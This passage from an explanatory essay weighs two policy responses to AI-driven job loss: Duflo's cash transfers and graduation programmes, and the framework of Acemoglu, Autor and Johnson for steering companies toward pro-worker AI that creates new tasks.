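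Duflo's climate plan is a possible model for the second option. Everyone in the hottest regions would receive a basic income, and people elsewhere would receive money automatically when a heatwave passed a set threshold. She told Samuelson about a trial run of this kind of help in Bangladesh, where people who got cash before a predicted flood were able to protect their animals and reach safety. Automatic payments also spare people from having to apply, and Banerjee told Mongabay India that workers will stay home on a dangerously hot day only if they are certain they will get the money.

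Unlike temperature, the loss of a particular person's job to AI can't be measured directly. Employers may have several reasons for dismissing someone, and graduates who were never hired have no dismissal to report. A workable rule would probably have to ignore the cause and pay people in any occupation or town where employment fell sharply. Some of the money would go to people AI had not harmed, but that seems acceptable if it also reaches those it had.

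### Keeping people in work

Money replaces a worker's wage but not the other things a job provides. In a 2020 lecture with Duflo about their book *Good Economics for Hard Times*, Banerjee said the aim was to restore "not just people's earnings but way of living" (UNSW Centre for Ideas).

Duflo also drew a lesson from the pandemic, telling Mangia that benefits and direct cheques had prevented a large rise in poverty in the United States, even though many people lost their jobs. She thought Europe had done better still by keeping people in their jobs and paying them through their employers, which preserved a sense of normality. Both approaches partly failed people who were already extremely poor and outside the system.

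Paying employers to keep staff made sense in 2020 because restaurants and shops would reopen. If AI can permanently do a translator's work, the same subsidy would pay for a job that won't be needed again. It could still be worthwhile for a translator of 60, who has little time to build another career and would otherwise spend the last years before retirement looking for work, but it might only delay a career change for a translator of 30.

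One programme Duflo has studied has helped people into a new way of earning a living. BRAC, a Bangladeshi organisation, designed it for people, such as farmhands and beggars, who are too poor to use even small loans. Each participant receives a productive asset, often a cow or a few goats, along with a stipend for the first weeks and about 18 months of regular coaching. The support roughly doubles the cost. Duflo and her colleagues tested the programme in six more countries, and it worked in all but Honduras. In India, participants were still much better off ten years later, partly because their grown children could travel further for better jobs.

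She told Clement about a less encouraging result from Bangladesh. The programme did more for participants who started out slightly less poor, because it lifted them past a threshold beyond which they could keep improving. The poorest received too little to reach it and stayed poor.

A programme that gave people livestock in rural Bangladesh is weak evidence about office work, but it suggests that a government should not spread a fixed budget so thinly that nobody gets enough to change occupation. A three-week course may be wasted on someone who needs a year of training, an income during that year and help finding a first job afterwards.

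### Making workers' skills more valuable

All these policies help people after a technology is introduced, without shaping the technology itself. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) want governments to influence the kinds of technology that companies build. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

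Their reasoning starts from the premise that expertise pays only if it is scarce and necessary for something people value. Children's lives depend on school crossing guards, who typically earn around $40,000 a year in the United States, while air traffic controllers earn about $145,000. Their pay differs mainly because almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard within three days, whereas a controller needs years of training.

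Acemoglu and colleagues use three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay is $79,000, to illustrate how AI can affect expertise. The first gives an untrained person exact instructions for the job. Airlines then have no reason to pay for a mechanic's training, and wages fall even if the airlines hire more people. The second advises trained mechanics on difficult faults and handles their paperwork. It makes them better at their work but also lets novices do jobs that only veterans could do before, so the veterans face more competition. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Demand for that work is growing and hardly anyone does it yet, so the newcomers don't displace other workers.

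They class only technology that creates new tasks, as the spacecraft tool does, as unambiguously pro-worker. They class automation as not pro-worker and tools that speed up existing work as ambiguous, because higher output can push down the price of what workers produce. New tasks have mattered a great deal in the past. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

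In the Argentine trial, an AI assistant brought less educated people close to the performance of more educated ones. Acemoglu and colleagues would call the assistant expertise-leveling, meaning that it lets less expert workers do tasks that used to require more expertise. It creates losers as well as winners, and the likely losers include Duflo's 40-year-old, whose pay depends on experience that newcomers no longer need.

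Acemoglu and colleagues think companies build too little pro-worker AI because they expect to make more money from automation, and because the AI community's highest goal is to build machines that exceed all human capabilities. Their nine policy directions include investing in AI for health care and education, changing a tax code that they think favours some investments over others, giving workers a voice, and protecting workers' expertise from companies that would take it without paying. They would also loosen occupational licensing, so that people with better tools could do more kinds of work.

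They expect AI to work better as a collaborator than as a replacement in many jobs, because a replacement must be almost flawless, while an adviser can make mistakes and still be useful. An imperfect laser level still helps a contractor, but nobody would accept a spreadsheet that made up numbers. This is the most fragile part of the case because it depends on AI remaining less reliable than the experts it advises, and each improvement in reliability makes it easier to replace them. Policymakers would then have to hold back a profitable use of the technology, which is much harder than encouraging a neglected one.

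The two approaches are compatible, and each makes up for some of the other's limits. If policy steered companies towards tools that create new work, fewer people would need Duflo's social protection. Such policies will not help everyone, though, and they offer little to people whose skills have already lost their value. Her taxes and transfers could support these people, but could not by themselves restore the standing that came with a skilled job.

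Neither approach solves the problem of the sticky labour market. Even if the spacecraft tool works perfectly and a 50-year-old mechanic learns a new trade at home in a few months, the rocket companies may be a thousand miles away. The mechanic has a mortgage, a partner with a job and an elderly parent nearby. As in Rangpur, knowing about work elsewhere may not be enough to make someone move.
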